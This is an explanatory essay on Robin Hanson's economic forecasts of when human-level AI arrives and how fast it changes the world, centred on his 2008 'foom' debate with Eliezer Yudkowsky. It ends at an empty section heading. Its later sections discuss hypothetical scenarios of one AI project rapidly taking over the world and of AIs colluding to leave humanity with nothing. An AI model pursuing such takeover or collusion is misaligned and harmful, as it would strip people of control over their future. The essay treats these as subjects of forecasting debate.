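# Robin Hanson and the Economists Who Expected Human-Level AI to Take Decades or Centuries, 2008 to 2026

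## Two separate questions: when AI arrives and how fast it then changes things

Robin Hanson, an American economist at George Mason University, has argued since the 2000s that artificial intelligence (AI) will improve through many small advances and will take many decades, perhaps centuries, to match human abilities. In AI circles he is best known for debating Eliezer Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in late 2008. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thought that one AI might improve itself so fast that it outgrew the rest of the world, and the debate called such a burst of self-improvement "foom". The posts make up most of the book by Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. A small body of work grew from Hanson's side of the argument. It treats AI the way economists treat other technologies, starting from growth statistics and the record of past inventions.

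Hanson came to economics late, after working on AI from the mid-1980s to 1993. According to his university biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, he took two master's degrees at Chicago, one in physics and one in philosophy, and spent nine years programming for research projects at NASA and the aerospace company Lockheed. He then earned a doctorate in social science at the California Institute of Technology and took a post at George Mason. His years as a programmer influenced his views. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies when and how advanced AI might arrive, he recalled that researchers' papers often presented a system's architecture, its overall design, as the important thing. As far as he could see, the good systems were good because somebody had put in a lot of work to make the whole design function.

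### The terms

*Human-level AI* means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, at similar quality and cost. An AI that could do almost any desk job for about what a person costs would qualify, but AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion of the board game Go in 2016, does not, because it can only play Go. Some people use other definitions, and the choice of definition changes the forecast date. Hanson pointed out to AI Impacts that AI researchers in one survey expected it to take about twice as long for most people to lose their jobs as for computers to become able to do almost everything, though the two events should happen close together.

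A *timeline* is a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. Forecasters usually give the year by which they think it is 50% likely to have arrived, so someone whose timeline is "2060" may still see a real chance that it arrives by 2035.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI's influence grows from modest to overwhelming. It is slow if it takes years or decades and involves many actors, and fast if it takes days or months, perhaps inside a single project. Gradual progress can still be alarmingly quick. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where each spot is only a little lower than the next but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely. In Davidson's model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able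 to do all of them.

Taking an *outside view* means forecasting from similar past cases rather than from how the present case works. A homeowner whose builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks takes the outside view by asking how long the neighbours' kitchens took. Hanson did much the same with AI, telling AI Impacts that there had been booms of excitement in the 1930s, in the 1960s and 1970s, and in the 1990s, that people had pointed to amazing demonstrations each time, and that the boom of the 2010s looked like another. Much of his quarrel with Yudkowsky was over whether such a record can bear on AI at all. Yudkowsky replied that "the future contains a feedback loop that the past does not".

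### Four positions

The date when AI arrives does not determine how fast it then changes things. Suppose that superhuman AI needs an amount of computing that nobody can afford until 2090, and that AI good enough to upend a few industries needs a third as much. If affordable computing is tripling every year by then, AI moves from the lower threshold to the higher one in about a year, so a very long timeline goes with a very short takeoff. If computing is growing slowly, the two thresholds are decades apart. Forecasters have defended all four combinations of short or long timelines with fast or slow takeoffs.

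Hanson expected AI to come late and its gains to be spread out. In the 2019 interview he put human-level AI at least a century away, perhaps several centuries, and he doubted foom without ruling it out. But he expected rapid change once human-level AI arrived. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2013) summarised Hanson's scenario as one in which computer emulations of human brains, cheap to copy, would quickly transform the labour market and the whole economy. In Hanson's case, "gradual" describes how the technology improves and how many parties share in it, not the growth rate that follows.

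In 2008 Yudkowsky expected a sudden and local takeoff. He wrote in the Hanson and Yudkowsky volume that an AI that rewrites its own thinking should "either flatline or FOOM", and that only an oddly exact law of diminishing returns would take it through the "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole" between the two. The FOOM might take weeks or even hours. He was far less committal about when AI would arrive. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue he wrote in 2021, a character modelled on the roboticist Hans Moravec calculates that strong AI should appear around 2010. Yudkowsky's own character doubts the method but concedes that, for all he knows at that point, the date could turn out right. The dialogue is later evidence of what he thought in 2008, but it fits his argument at the time, which concerned what happens after AI reaches a threshold and left open when that would be.

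In a 2018 essay, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the usual definition of a slow takeoff, in which the world economy completes a doubling within some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The AI Impacts wiki quotes this definition alongside a description of a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes to days. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so even a "slow" takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. The definition includes no date, so a takeoff in the 2030s or the 2130s could meet it.

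The remaining combination, late but sudden, is rarer. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen comes near it in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). By AGI (artificial general intelligence) he means something with very large effects on the world, like those humanity has had, which is a higher bar than human-level office work. He gave it a 3% to 10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and another 40% to 45% in the 45 or so years after that, with a median of "2075ish". He thought that AI still lacked some ideas and that nobody knew how many. In a comment beneath the post, he allowed that a single further insight about how to tie things together might "open the floodgates". That comment concerns how abruptly the last obstacle could fall and is not a full theory of takeoff, so his place in the table is less certain than the other three.

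| | Gradual gains, many actors | Sudden gains |
|---|---|---|
| **Late date** | Hanson, 2019: a century or more away, by many small steps | Benson-Tilsen, 2023: median around 2075, perhaps one insight from the floodgates |
| **No late date** | Christiano, 2018: a four-year doubling of output before a one-year doubling, no year named | Yudkowsky, 2008: "flatline or FOOM", no year named |

The terms make it easy to confuse when AI arrives with how fast it then changes things. The online post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* warns that readers will predictably take "slow takeoff" to imply a longer timeline. Christiano had written in an essay that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) went over the essay together, Yudkowsky called that phrasing disingenuous. Both descriptions are defensible because they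 use different reference points. If the date of superintelligence is fixed, a slow takeoff puts the first big effects earlier, since they have to come before that date. Yudkowsky instead counted from today, and people who believe in slow takeoff usually expect the big effects later than he does.

Measuring AI's arrival by economic output makes the two questions harder to separate. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* rightly objects to the habit of dating AI's arrival to the first year in which world output doubles. Under that definition, AI hasn't arrived until growth has already taken off. The definition also gives no arrival date for the future Yudkowsky mainly expected in 2021, in which growth would stay near 5% a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone, because output would never double in a year.

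The two questions are logically independent, but the same evidence can bear on both. In a slow takeoff of Christiano's kind, the economy finishes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. Someone who expects both a slow takeoff and a one-year doubling beginning in 2030 must therefore expect growth to have risen sharply by 2026 at the latest, so a very near date leaves little time for a slow takeoff. Hanson's two answers also both drew on his belief that progress in most fields comes in many small pieces, which made him doubt foom and feel confident that a distant goal would stay distant.

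### Who belongs to the tradition

Strictly defined, the tradition includes only arguments from the economic record that human-level AI will arrive late. It is small, and for long stretches Hanson was nearly its only author. The forecasters closest to him adopted his practice of asking AI researchers how far their own field has come. AI Impacts also favors historical data, and checked Christiano's definition against estimates of world output through history, but it is not committed to Hanson's dates.

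Others, most obviously Christiano, agree with Hanson on only one of the two questions. A post on the economics site Econlib welcoming the 2013 book agreed with him that a superintelligence would arrive gradually and in a decentralised way, if it arrived, but expressed surprise that he found the idea plausible at all. The economists who have granted since 2023 that AI will be very capable, but still expect the economy to change slowly, share Hanson's methods more than his timeline. The philosopher Toby Ord told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improving AI probably would not set off an intelligence explosion and that AGI could easily be more than ten years off. That puts Ord among the cautious in 2026, but his figure of ten years differs from Hanson's by a factor of ten.

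### The case for waiting, and the reply

Some forecasters cared about both questions because they feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. To them, a late arrival meant that preparation could perhaps wait, and a gradual takeoff meant that problems would probably appear first on a small scale. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* reports that people generally consider slow takeoff safer, because AI would be a large presence in the world well before it surpassed humans. The post finds that slow takeoff is safer overall, though the case is not clear-cut.

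In a December 2008 comment, reprinted in his book with Yudkowsky, Hanson agreed that someone should work on Yudkowsky's problem. But he asked whether there was no way to put off the thinking until the problem appeared, because, he said, having an answer ready for an unlikely event takes a lot of resources.

Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that early work to prepare for AI needs some special leverage that later work would lack. People who wait will know more about what AI looks like and how it fits into the economy, and they will have more resources to work with if they save now. Foom would provide that leverage. If an AI appears all at once, complete and beyond influence, only work done beforehand counts, and since nobody knows when the AI will appear, the work must start immediately. Hanson accepted this reasoning but rejected the scenario, or at least the probability others gave it. He said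 that as more people distanced themselves from foom, he had not heard many other reasons for haste.

Hanson's interviewers, Asya Bergal and Robert Long, suggested a reason to work on AI risk now even if AI is far off. People can build up a field of researchers, and some of the problems they study will carry over. Hanson compared this to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. He said it would have been absurd to found a field of nuclear-conflict studies then, because a field is worth building only shortly before somebody needs it. He granted that engineers study accidents that have never happened, but said they work from the plans of a particular power plant and ask what follows if a certain strut breaks or pipe bursts. He also worried that premature alarm would teach the public to ignore warnings about AI, as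 it has learned to ignore enthusiasts who have announced the age of space colonisation for fifty years. He still wanted some people to work on AI risk, and thought a hundred would probably be enough and even ten might be. His complaint was that the far larger number of people who think about the future on the side spend so much of that thought on AI.

Hanson said that his argument for waiting depends on both of his answers, the late date and the small steps. Suppose human-level AI is on average two centuries away but could come in one leap, equally likely in any year. The chance is then one in 200 each year, which Hanson called "pretty high", and almost 10% over twenty years. The forecast narrows to something like two centuries give or take 10% only if progress comes in small steps, and only then is it safe to put the problem off for a while. Of the four cells in the table, only Hanson's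 supports waiting.

The year-1,000 comparison also works only if human-level AI is far off, which is the point in dispute. It sounds decisive because we know that nuclear weapons were then more than nine centuries away. The same request sounds prudent when put to physicists in 1935. Hanson conceded the general point, saying that building a field makes sense when the time it takes roughly matches the time left, and is crazy when the two differ by a factor of ten or a thousand. When Bergal described safety research aimed at systems like those of 2019, Hanson had no objection to it for someone who believed that such systems might reach human level within 20 years. He thought that unlikely, so the disagreement over what to do came from a disagreement over the date.

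The most damaging reply to Hanson comes from Benson-Tilsen, who also expected a long wait. He argued that some useful work takes 20 or 50 years, so people must begin it now even if AI arrives in 2075. His favourite example is raising human intelligence, so that more capable people can work on the problem of controlling AI. If funders all pick the few projects that look best for the next ten years, such work will not get done, even if their shared forecast is correct. This is a weakness in the argument from opportunity cost, which assumes that money saved today can buy the same understanding later. Money can hire more researchers, but they will not speed up the work much if each discovery depends on the one before.

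Hanson's premise that later generations will be richer and better informed can instead support preparing now for an early arrival of AI, even if one thinks it improbable. If AI comes late, those generations will do most of the preparation, and do it better. Effort today therefore matters most if AI comes early, when there are no later generations to rely on.

As a safeguard, Hanson proposed that experts track how close AI is to solving various problems, so that "when you are close, you could trigger people" to begin building the field. Waiting could then work even if the expected arrival date is wrong, provided that somebody builds the tracking system, progress is smooth enough to show up in it, and the warning leaves enough time for the work. By Benson-Tilsen's figures, the warning would have to come 20 to 50 years ahead.

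## Economic growth models that came before the debate, 1998 to 2008

Ten years before he debated Yudkowsky, Hanson was using growth economics to work out how machines with human abilities would affect output and wages. In his early papers he expected very fast growth once such machines existed, as he still did in 2019, but those papers do not include his later expectation of a long wait before the machines arrived. Most of the dates he estimated from economic history in those years fell within the twenty-first century, and one was 2025.

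### Machines that help workers, then replace them

Economists have known since at least 1821, when David Ricardo wrote on the subject, that machines able to replace workers could dramatically affect wages. Yet machines have mostly raised the demand for skilled labour. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which he announced in September 1998, presents a model in which machines raise that demand at some times and replace workers at others.

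Machines and people are substitutes within a single job but complements across different jobs, where doing one job better makes the others more valuable. Hanson illustrated the difference with cars in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*. Mass production in the 1920s raised the pay of people who designed cars and lowered the pay of saddle makers. While computers are expensive, they do only the few jobs that suit them best, and wages rise with the economy. As computers get cheaper, they take over more jobs. Eventually they can do almost any job, and wages fall with computer prices because nobody will pay a person much more than a machine would cost.

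The simplest version of the model adds machine workers to a standard growth equation:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. L counts people and machine workers alike. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input, so 1% more labour raises output by α%. Hanson derived the steady growth rate:

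g = (a + α·n + γ·c) / (1 − β − γ)

Here a is the growth rate of technology, n is that of the human population, and c is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson set a at 1% and n at 1.5%, and assumed that computer prices halve every two years, which makes c about 35%. With α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, the economy grows 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. When machines can do human work, labour's weight in the formula passes to computers, so α drops to zero and γ rises to 0.27. Growth rises to 45% a year and the economy doubles every 18 months. The size of the human population no longer limits growth, because investors can have as many machine workers built as they want to employ. On these figures, the machine workforce doubles about every ten months and human wages halve every two years.

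The income of people who own capital grows along with this economy. Wages can also recover if customers insist on being served by a person. When Hanson gave human labour a weight of 0.05 instead of zero, wages rose with output again and the doubling time lengthened only to 27 months.

Nearly all of the jump comes from c. If computer prices stopped falling, the same formula would give steady growth of 2.9% a year without machine workers and 4.3% with them. Hanson still thought his estimate was conservative, because he had held the pace of technical progress fixed even as the economy sped up. When he let technology improve with experience, cutting human labour's weight from 0.25 to 0.241 shortened the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. A forecast this sensitive to a small change is of little use, and he kept the fixed rates.

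Hanson also worked out a version in which machines take over jobs one type at a time, starting where the human advantage is smallest. In one example, people's advantage over machines is three times as large in jobs that are fairly hard to automate (the 75th percentile) as in jobs that are fairly easy (the 25th). Machines could then go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three quarters in four years, provided output per person grew by 22% a year. The change is gradual but still very quick, much as in Davidson's later model.

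The equations don't set a date for any of this. Hanson wrote that "there is no special date when machine intelligence is 'invented'", only computers that slowly get cheaper for the same work. The equations also leave out machines smarter than people, as Yudkowsky (2013) pointed out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. For Hanson, that was part of the result's appeal, because ordinary workers would be enough to speed up growth tenfold if factories could make them.

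### Why factories matter

Hanson later put the point about factories more simply in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Factories can already double physical capital within a few weeks to a few months. The economy grows far more slowly because equipment needs people to run it, and people take about twenty years to raise and train. Extra machines would sit idle without workers, so growth comes mainly from innovation. Hanson argued that if factories could also make substitutes for almost all workers, the economy could double every month or so.

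Economists call this an AK model, after the equation Y = AK, where Y is output, K is capital (including the machine workers), and A is the output per unit of capital. If people reinvest a share s of output, capital grows at the rate s × A. If capital produced its own value every month and people reinvested 70% of that, the economy would double in a month.

The equation holds only if doubling the capital exactly doubles the output. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that if returns fall even slightly short of that, growth eventually slows to an ordinary pace. The objection is good against the AK model but weaker against the 1998 model. In the 1998 model, doubling every input multiplies output by only about 1.7, but growth stays high because computers keep getting cheaper.

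A reader of Hanson's post raised a different problem. If a factory needs a person to push a button each time it copies itself, the number of factories can grow no faster, in the long run, than the number of people available to push buttons. Hanson's argument therefore applies only after machines have replaced nearly everyone, and a few jobs that are hard to automate could delay that period for a long time.

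Factories also take time to build. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, construction usually takes 10 to 12 months in China, six at the fastest, and more than two years in most Western countries. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government data on purchases between industries to estimate that a fully automated economy would double its physical output about once a year, close to the 18 months in the 1998 model. Doubling every month would require machines to build factories about ten times faster than Chinese builders do now, which may be possible but needs a separate argument.

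### Growth modes and the next speed-up

Hanson projected even faster growth without relying on any theory of machines. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, first written in 1998 and revised in 2000, he looked for a simple curve that would fit 54 estimates of world output over two million years. He found that history looked like a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before. He called these periods growth modes.

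Hanson fitted the data in two ways. One model adds four steadily growing terms. The other combines three terms with a formula that lets each transition be sharp or gradual. In the second model, farming displaces hunting abruptly, which makes sense because both needed the same land and labour. Industry takes over from farming slowly, since each helped the other grow.

| Growth mode | Doubling time, four terms added | Speed-up | Doubling time, three terms blended | Speed-up |
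|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 860 years | about 270-fold | 909 years | about 250-fold |
| Unnamed middle term | 58 years | about 15-fold | none | |
| Industry | 15 years | about 4-fold (57-fold over farming) | 6.3 years | about 140-fold |

In the 2008 article, Hanson rounded the two speed-ups to 250-fold for farming and 60-fold for industry, and asked what would follow if the next transition resembled them. The world economy was then doubling about every 15 years. A 60-fold speed-up would shorten that to three months, and a 250-fold speed-up to about 22 days. Hanson instead gave "a week to a month", which does not follow from a 15-year doubling time. It roughly matches the blended fit's doubling time of 6.3 years, which yields 9 to 38 days, so he seems to have combined numbers from the two versions. At any of these rates, the economy would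 grow more in a year than it now does in half a century.

Such a change would be hard to see coming. In an essay that a blog reposted as *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2006), Hanson supposed that the next transition would be as gradual as the industrial one and that world growth stood at 6% in 2040. Growth would rise in 2041 by no more than an ordinary fluctuation, then reach 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044 and 500% by 2046. In a 2000 mailing-list message, Hanson had called his result "a fantastic and radical prediction, to be sure, but perhaps worthy of further study".

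### How much weight the series can bear

Two transitions between modes of human economic growth give little basis for predicting another. Hanson added a third comparison by treating the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years, as an earlier mode. But he acknowledged that brain size isn't obviously a kind of economic output. If the brain era doesn't belong in the series, only the 60-fold and 250-fold figures remain, and they differ by a factor of about four.

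The ancient data are poor too. Nobody recorded output before modern times, so the economic historian Brad DeLong estimated it from population and a rule linking population growth to income. For the hunting era, Hanson replaced DeLong's oldest figures with two newer ones, about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. The population had reached roughly four million by the start of farming. It had doubled between eight and nine times in two million years, which gives the doubling time in the table. Hanson uses "mode" to mean a period of steady growth, but an average between such distant endpoints can't show that growth was steady in between.

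For the early farming era, Hanson's series relies on population estimates that the economist Michael Kremer used in 1993. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel was mainly criticising the rival idea that growth has accelerated smoothly all along. He thought a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution fitted the evidence at least as well, which leaves Hanson with one well-attested transition. A commenter replied that a model with three separate modes should fit better because it has more numbers to adjust, but that it still fits the years after 1500 terribly.

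Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a single smooth curve, rather than separate growth modes, in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, with random shocks along the way. The farming and industrial revolutions are only small deviations from that curve, and the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047. Infinite output is physically impossible, and Roodman took the result only as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. Hanson had tried a simpler smooth curve in 2000 and rejected it because its average error was 10%, compared with less than 2% for his modes. The choice between modes and smooth acceleration matters a great deal for forecasting, but the data are too rough to settle it.

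Hanson tested his method using only data up to 1900. The four-term version predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century; the actual figure was 37-fold. The blended version, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth and placed the shift to industry around 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method estimated growth rates better than dates.

The blended version does not fit later data well either. It implies that the world economy was growing about 5% a year in 2000 and would grow slightly faster each year after that. According to Roodman, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of less than 4% a year.

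### From 2025 to several centuries

Hanson estimated when the next transition would come by assuming that each growth mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. Output doubled about nine times under hunting and seven times under farming. It had already doubled about ten times under industry by 2008, so he wrote that the world seemed "already overdue" for another transition. Using the 16 doublings of the brain era instead gave a date of about 2075. In the 2000 paper, different versions of the calculation had produced dates from 1963 to 2162. Several had already passed when he published them, and most of the others fell between 2032 and 2075. His final estimate was a dramatic change "within the next century".

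Hanson's other statements from the period were similar. In a June 1998 message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he wrote that a faster growth mode might begin within about 50 years. That September he cited a median estimate of around 2025 for the shift to an economy that doubles every year or two. That date has passed without the shift, but a median estimate leaves an even chance that it comes later.

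He didn't hold these forecasts very firmly. Hanson opens the 2008 article by saying he expects an upheaval greater than the Industrial Revolution within the lifetime of "our grandchildren". But he complained on Overcoming Bias that the printed wording was a bit too bold, and that his draft had said only that such a change "may" come.

Hanson did give a later date in an early essay, *Is a singularity just around the corner* (1998). He looked at how much of its income the world saves and reinvests, and calculated that the trend would bring very fast growth in roughly a century and a half. He thought it unlikely that any single technology could bring it sooner. Cheaper electricity, for instance, makes little difference while wires and trained staff cost as much as before. When the essay on growth modes appeared in 2004, the programmer Hal Finney asked on a mailing list how it fitted with the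 1998 essay. Part of the answer is in the 2008 article, where Hanson observed that wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. A machine that could replace human labour would therefore improve almost every investment at once, as the 1998 essay required. This explains how one technology could have so large an effect, but it does not reconcile the dates in the two essays.

In 2016 Hanson still told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that brain emulations might arrive "sometime in the next century". Three years later he put human-level AI at least a century away and perhaps several, although the growth series had not changed. The estimate of centuries comes from a different extrapolation, based on how little of the work people do AI has taken over so far. In the 2025 podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, with the forecasters Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, one of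 the speakers said that Hanson likes to extend this trend and that it gives an answer of "centuries or something", which Erdil and Besiroglu did not accept.

Both extrapolations take the outside view, and they disagree by a century or more. Hanson could accept both if something other than AI caused the next growth mode, but he had named intelligent machines as its most likely cause. In 2013 Yudkowsky objected that a forecaster can find a precedent for almost any view of AI, because world output, scientific papers, computer chips and the evolution of the human brain have all followed different curves. He wanted a causal model that explained each curve's shape. Hanson distrusted models built on quantities that nobody had measured, and he used the growth modes as evidence against foom in the 2008 debate.

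## The 2008 debate over a sudden, local AI takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky first argued over the growth modes in June 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. They resumed the debate that November and continued into December, with guest posts from the researcher Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller. Six days into the November exchange, Hanson listed what he thought they agreed on: machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, it would more likely than not appear within a century, and some people should work on making it "friendly", meaning that its goals would be good for humanity.

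Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most over whether a single hand-coded AI could go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. The exchange contains few other probabilities and few dates.

| | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | A transition of a few years at most, then an economy that doubles every week to month | An AI overtakes everyone within weeks or hours |
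| **Concentration in one project** | Under 1% for a sudden takeover by one hand-coded AI | Over 10%, by Hanson's guess |
| **Date** | More likely than not within a century; brain emulations in about two to six decades | "The next few decades", in Hanson's summary |

Counted from 2008, Hanson's range for emulations was 2028 to 2068. He expected them to come before hand-coded AI, which most of the older AI researchers thought was many decades off. Yudkowsky deliberately avoided giving figures. He had once estimated when human-level AI would arrive by extrapolating the growth of computing power, but he came to think that the hardware an AI needs depends on how well the AI is designed, which past hardware trends can't show. He said that progress should speed up at some point, but wouldn't say by how much.

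### An AI that rewrites what does its thinking

Yudkowsky's case starts from the difference between a process that designs things and the things it designs. Cats, for example, are a product of evolution but did not change how it works. Similarly, scientific discoveries led to further discoveries, but people made them with the same kind of brain that the first farmers had. A few inventions did change the process that produced them, as when sexual reproduction altered how natural selection works. Yudkowsky thought such changes were rare and shallow, and that an AI able to rewrite its own code would make them routine, because each better design would also be better at designing.

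He then gave reasons to expect sudden jumps in AI ability as well as faster progress. One improvement can set off a *cascade* of others. For example, farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debts, and those records to writing, while surplus food allowed some people to specialise. An *insight* such as calculus makes a class of problems easy to solve, so programmers who have an insight into intelligence could suddenly pull ahead of those who lack it. The AI would improve even faster once it could do AI research itself.

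A *cycle* is a cascade that repeats in the same form. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The number k is the average number of neutrons from one split that cause another. In Chicago k reached 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. A tiny change in the design that left k at 0.9994 would have kept the reaction from sustaining itself, and the neutron count would have leveled off instead of growing.

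He called the last source of jumps *magic*, meaning shortcuts that a smarter mind would find and he could not foresee. That is a good reason to be uncertain about an AI's speed, but it isn't evidence that the speed will be high.

Most self-improvement soon runs out, as Yudkowsky showed with a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions and can make the code run faster. Suppose a compiler makes itself 20% faster and so has time to find 20% more improvements. Its next version is 24% faster than the original, the one after that is 24.8% faster, and no later version passes 25%. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so k is 0.2. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, could even revise its rules for revising rules. It became champion of a war game called Traveller, but then it stalled too. Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires an AI good enough at improving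 itself that each gain brings another at least as large, and he had no measurement of how good it would have to be.

Yudkowsky's main evidence that minds can reach this point was human evolution. By his figure, people share 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees, and the two lines split only a few million years ago. Evolution worked on our ancestors at a roughly constant rate, and each further gain in intelligence did not take exponentially more time. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he added that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he called this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified.

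The fossil evidence counts against the view that each improvement to a mind is many times harder than the last. It is much weaker evidence about how quickly an AI could improve itself, because brains did not redesign themselves during evolution. Part of our lead over chimpanzees comes from knowledge that people have accumulated and passed on through language, which is closer to Hanson's view of what makes a mind powerful.

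Hanson tried to test the theory against economic history. He reasoned that if changes to the designer matter most, growth should have jumped most when human culture began and much less with writing and science. But he found that the arrival of humans, farming and industry had raised growth rates by similar factors. He also doubted that writing could have caused the farming revolution, since few people could write and their writing did little for farming.

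Yudkowsky replied that better design need not produce growth. For example, a new kind of wolf might hunt 20% better but burn 10% more energy, so the land would support fewer wolves. The reply is fair, but it makes his theory hard to check. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future change to the designer to speed up growth if past changes had no clear connection with it. Yudkowsky answered that the past changes had been rare and that a fully self-rewriting AI would be new. If so, historical evidence can't confirm his forecast and can do little to refute it.

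### Why UberTool does not take over the world

Hanson had opened the November exchange with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to spend millions on repeated rounds of improvement, keeping the best versions to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade a venture capitalist that UberTool had even a tiny chance. People have always used tools to improve tools, he noted, and such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

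The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated a mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and others spread its ideas. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart had seen a lot that others missed. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

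Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had improved only a small part of the work. Cutting and pasting is easier than retyping, but most of the work of writing is thinking of good arguments and sentences. Someone who expects a 20% gain because they overestimate typing's share of the work tenfold will get only 2%. A small team also relies mostly on advances made elsewhere. If it produces 1% of the advances it uses, making its staff 50% more productive speeds up its progress by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky thought the outcome might have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

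In his reply, he concedes that Hanson is right about ordinary companies. The same calculation applies to an AI project while it relies on outside chips, published research and human engineers. It stops applying only if the AI does most of the work that its own improvement depends on, and reaches that stage well before any rival's AI. Hanson did not believe that a single project could get so far ahead.

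### Whether the leader stays ahead

Hanson thought the size of a leader's advantage depended on how easily others could copy it. He listed more than a dozen factors, including leaks, common standards and shared suppliers, which keep competitors close together, and designs that depend on a few crucial choices, which spread them out. Early life wiped out every trace of its rivals, and humans left chimpanzees behind because useful genes rarely cross between species. But farmers and industrialists could imitate their neighbours, so the first to farm or industrialise gained far smaller leads. In his emulation scenario, Hanson found it hard to see how the first successful project could be much more than a year ahead.

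Hanson also thought that futurists underrated trade. In a 1999 essay that he posted again during the debate, he complained that they kept imagining self-sufficient space colonies, factories that make all their own parts, and small groups that build only on their own inventions. He wrote that isolated groups do become more capable over time, but less so than groups that trade.

Yudkowsky thought AI would weaken both of these restraints. A person cannot install an improved brain algorithm, and AI projects with different designs would struggle to use one another's advances. If an AI also had machines that could build almost anything from atoms, it could make its own chips and power plants and would no longer need suppliers. Speed would magnify small leads. Researchers running as software at 10,000 times human speed would do more than a year's work in an hour, so a rival one day behind would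 be decades behind in research time. Yudkowsky conceded that this example assumes fast hardware is already available when the software is finished. If the first emulations ran at a hundredth of human speed, they would give their owners no special advantage.

He also raised the possibility that many AIs would share their improvements, advance together and agree among themselves to leave humanity with nothing. This could happen without any single project winning, and neither copying nor trade would prevent it. Hanson's evidence about farmers and industrialists concerns competitors who can all use the new methods, and he did not show that humans would be among those competitors.

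Shulman used a more economic argument for a runaway leader. Suppose a project can run an emulated engineer for less than a human engineer's wage. It can put thousands or millions of copies to work on making emulations cheaper, and computing hardware limits its progress instead of the supply of experts. Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. If an emulated engineer costs $1 an hour to run and would rent for $50, a company that uses it in-house gives up $50 an hour in rent. The company has become rich, but its research is no cheaper than it would be for anyone else who can pay the rent. Miller added that rivals with good prospects could borrow the money.

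Hanson's reply works if the company rents its engineers out. Shulman argued that it would be wiser for the company to keep them for its own use for a while, because selling the technology would expose it to copying and destroy the monopoly. If the company kept them, even rivals with plenty of money would still have to hire humans. So the strength of Hanson's reply depends on how long a company or government can keep such a secret. Shulman thought that a few months was quite common and that any government that understood the stakes would take over the project. Hanson thought the revenue from selling early would probably be irresistible.

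Hanson also worried that talk of a race could bring one about. If each side believed the others were fighting for total victory, it would stop trading with them and fight for total victory too. Yudkowsky accepted this for technologies such as nanotechnology, where he thought a leader could get far ahead only if others stopped sharing. But he thought a single discovery could advance AI so much that one project would have the option of taking over, whatever everyone had expected.

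### Content or architecture

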